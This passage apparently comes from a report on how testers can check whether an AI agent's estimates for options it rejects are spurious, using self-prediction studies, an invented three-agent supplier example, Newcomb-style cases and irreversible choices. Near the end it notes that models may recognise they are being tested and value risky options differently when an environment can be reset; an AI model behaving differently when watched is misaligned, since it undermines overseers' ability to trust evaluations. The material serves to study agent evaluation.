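| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

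Seeing the questions helped the model, but being asked about itself did not. Its answers mostly reflected a theory of how AI assistants behave. The larger frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the data don't rule out a small improvement. When a high rate would be harmful, the models' first predictions for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than those for AI agents in general.

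Training a model on records of its own behavior improved some predictions but also changed the behavior, so the retrained model was partly describing how it behaved before the training. A designer who corrects a module's predictions about the agent may face a similar problem, because the correction can change what the agent does.

Earlier results on narrower tasks were more favorable. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Laine and colleagues found that several models predicted their own answers to individual prompts somewhat well, but were barely better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would apply. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behavior did better than other models trained to predict that model's behavior.

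A tester can measure this ability in the agent itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a suitable task, in which a model predicts the probabilities it will give to two actions after reasoning through an ethical dilemma. The tester could similarly ask the agent to predict what it will do after a forced choice, and then force the choice. If the prediction is wrong, the module's estimate may be wrong for the same reason.

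### An illustration with three agents

In this invented example, three agents each run a copy of the warehouse that earns $9,000 a month with its current supplier. After switching suppliers, each agent would renegotiate its delivery contract and earn $12,000. All three estimate that switching would bring in $7,000, and they would switch if the tester raised that estimate above $9,000. The table shows the estimate for switching after each intervention.

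| Intervention | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Tester states that a lottery has ruled out switching | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Tester states that a lottery has selected switching | $11,900 | $7,000 | $7,100 |
| Tester lists the suppliers in reverse order | $7,100 | $7,000 | $11,800 |
| Agent keeps its supplier for another year | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
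| Tester forces a switch and reports the profit | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |

Agent A has a self-fulfilling estimate. Its module assumed that the agent would keep its supplier and therefore would not renegotiate, so the estimate rises as soon as the module is told that the switch will happen. To rule out a general bias toward chosen options, the tester states that the agent will renegotiate if it switches. The estimate is then about $12,000 whatever the lottery's result.

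Agent B's module has an outdated price for the new supplier and can learn the current one only by placing an order. Neither news about the agent's choice nor another year with the old supplier changes the module's estimate. The estimate is spurious because the agent's choice prevents the module from learning the correct price.

Agent C undervalues whichever supplier comes second on the list. The tester can discover this without forcing a switch by asking in both orders. A tester who only forced the switch would get the same result from all three agents and could not tell which repair each one needed.

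### When others predict the agent

Forcing an agent's choice can give a tester the wrong answer if other people or programs respond to what they expect the agent to do, because an unexpected choice has different effects from a habitual one. In Garrabrant's version of the two-bill problem, the agent gains most from being expected to take the $5. A tester who unexpectedly forced it to take the $10 would find that the agent had undervalued that option, but an agent that always took the $10 would earn far less.

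The result depends on how far back the tester resets the situation. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor has read the code of an agent that takes only one box, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in that box. If the tester resets to just after the box is filled and forces the agent to take both boxes, the agent gets $1,001,000. If the tester instead resets to before the prediction and gives the predictor the code of an agent that takes both boxes, that agent gets $1,000.

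Both results are accurate, but to find out whether a different policy would earn more, a tester should change the policy before anyone predicts what the agent will do. If others predict from the agent's past behavior instead of its code, the new policy has to run long enough for them to adjust, as drivers did to the cautious self-driving cars.

### Choices that nobody can undo

An agent may pass all five steps on resettable tasks and still have spurious estimates about irreversible ones. When a task can be reset, the agent can try the options it rejected, and the results can correct a spurious estimate. Modules trained on such tasks may have seen the results of thousands of rejected options, so their estimates for those options may be good. A module that estimates the value of selling a company or deleting the only copy of a database has no such results to learn from.

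The agent may also behave differently during a test. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls could not detect whether models recognized that they were being tested. An agent that knows someone can restore the environment may have good reason to value risky options more highly than it would elsewhere.

Resetting also hides how much bad results matter, because the tester can restart a game after a disaster. In one comparison by Admoni and colleagues, branching raised the average return from 32.7 to 34.4. It also doubled the share of episodes that earned less than half the usual return, from 3.0% to 6.1%. The two sets of runs weren't perfectly matched, but the result shows that disasters can become more common even when the average improves.

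For an irreversible option, the tester can still check whether the choice depends on the estimate, and whether the estimate changes with the wording or with news of the decision. These checks can expose a suspicious estimate, but they can't show what the option is worth. For that, the tester needs evidence from a simulation, a smaller reversible trial or someone who has already taken a similar option.
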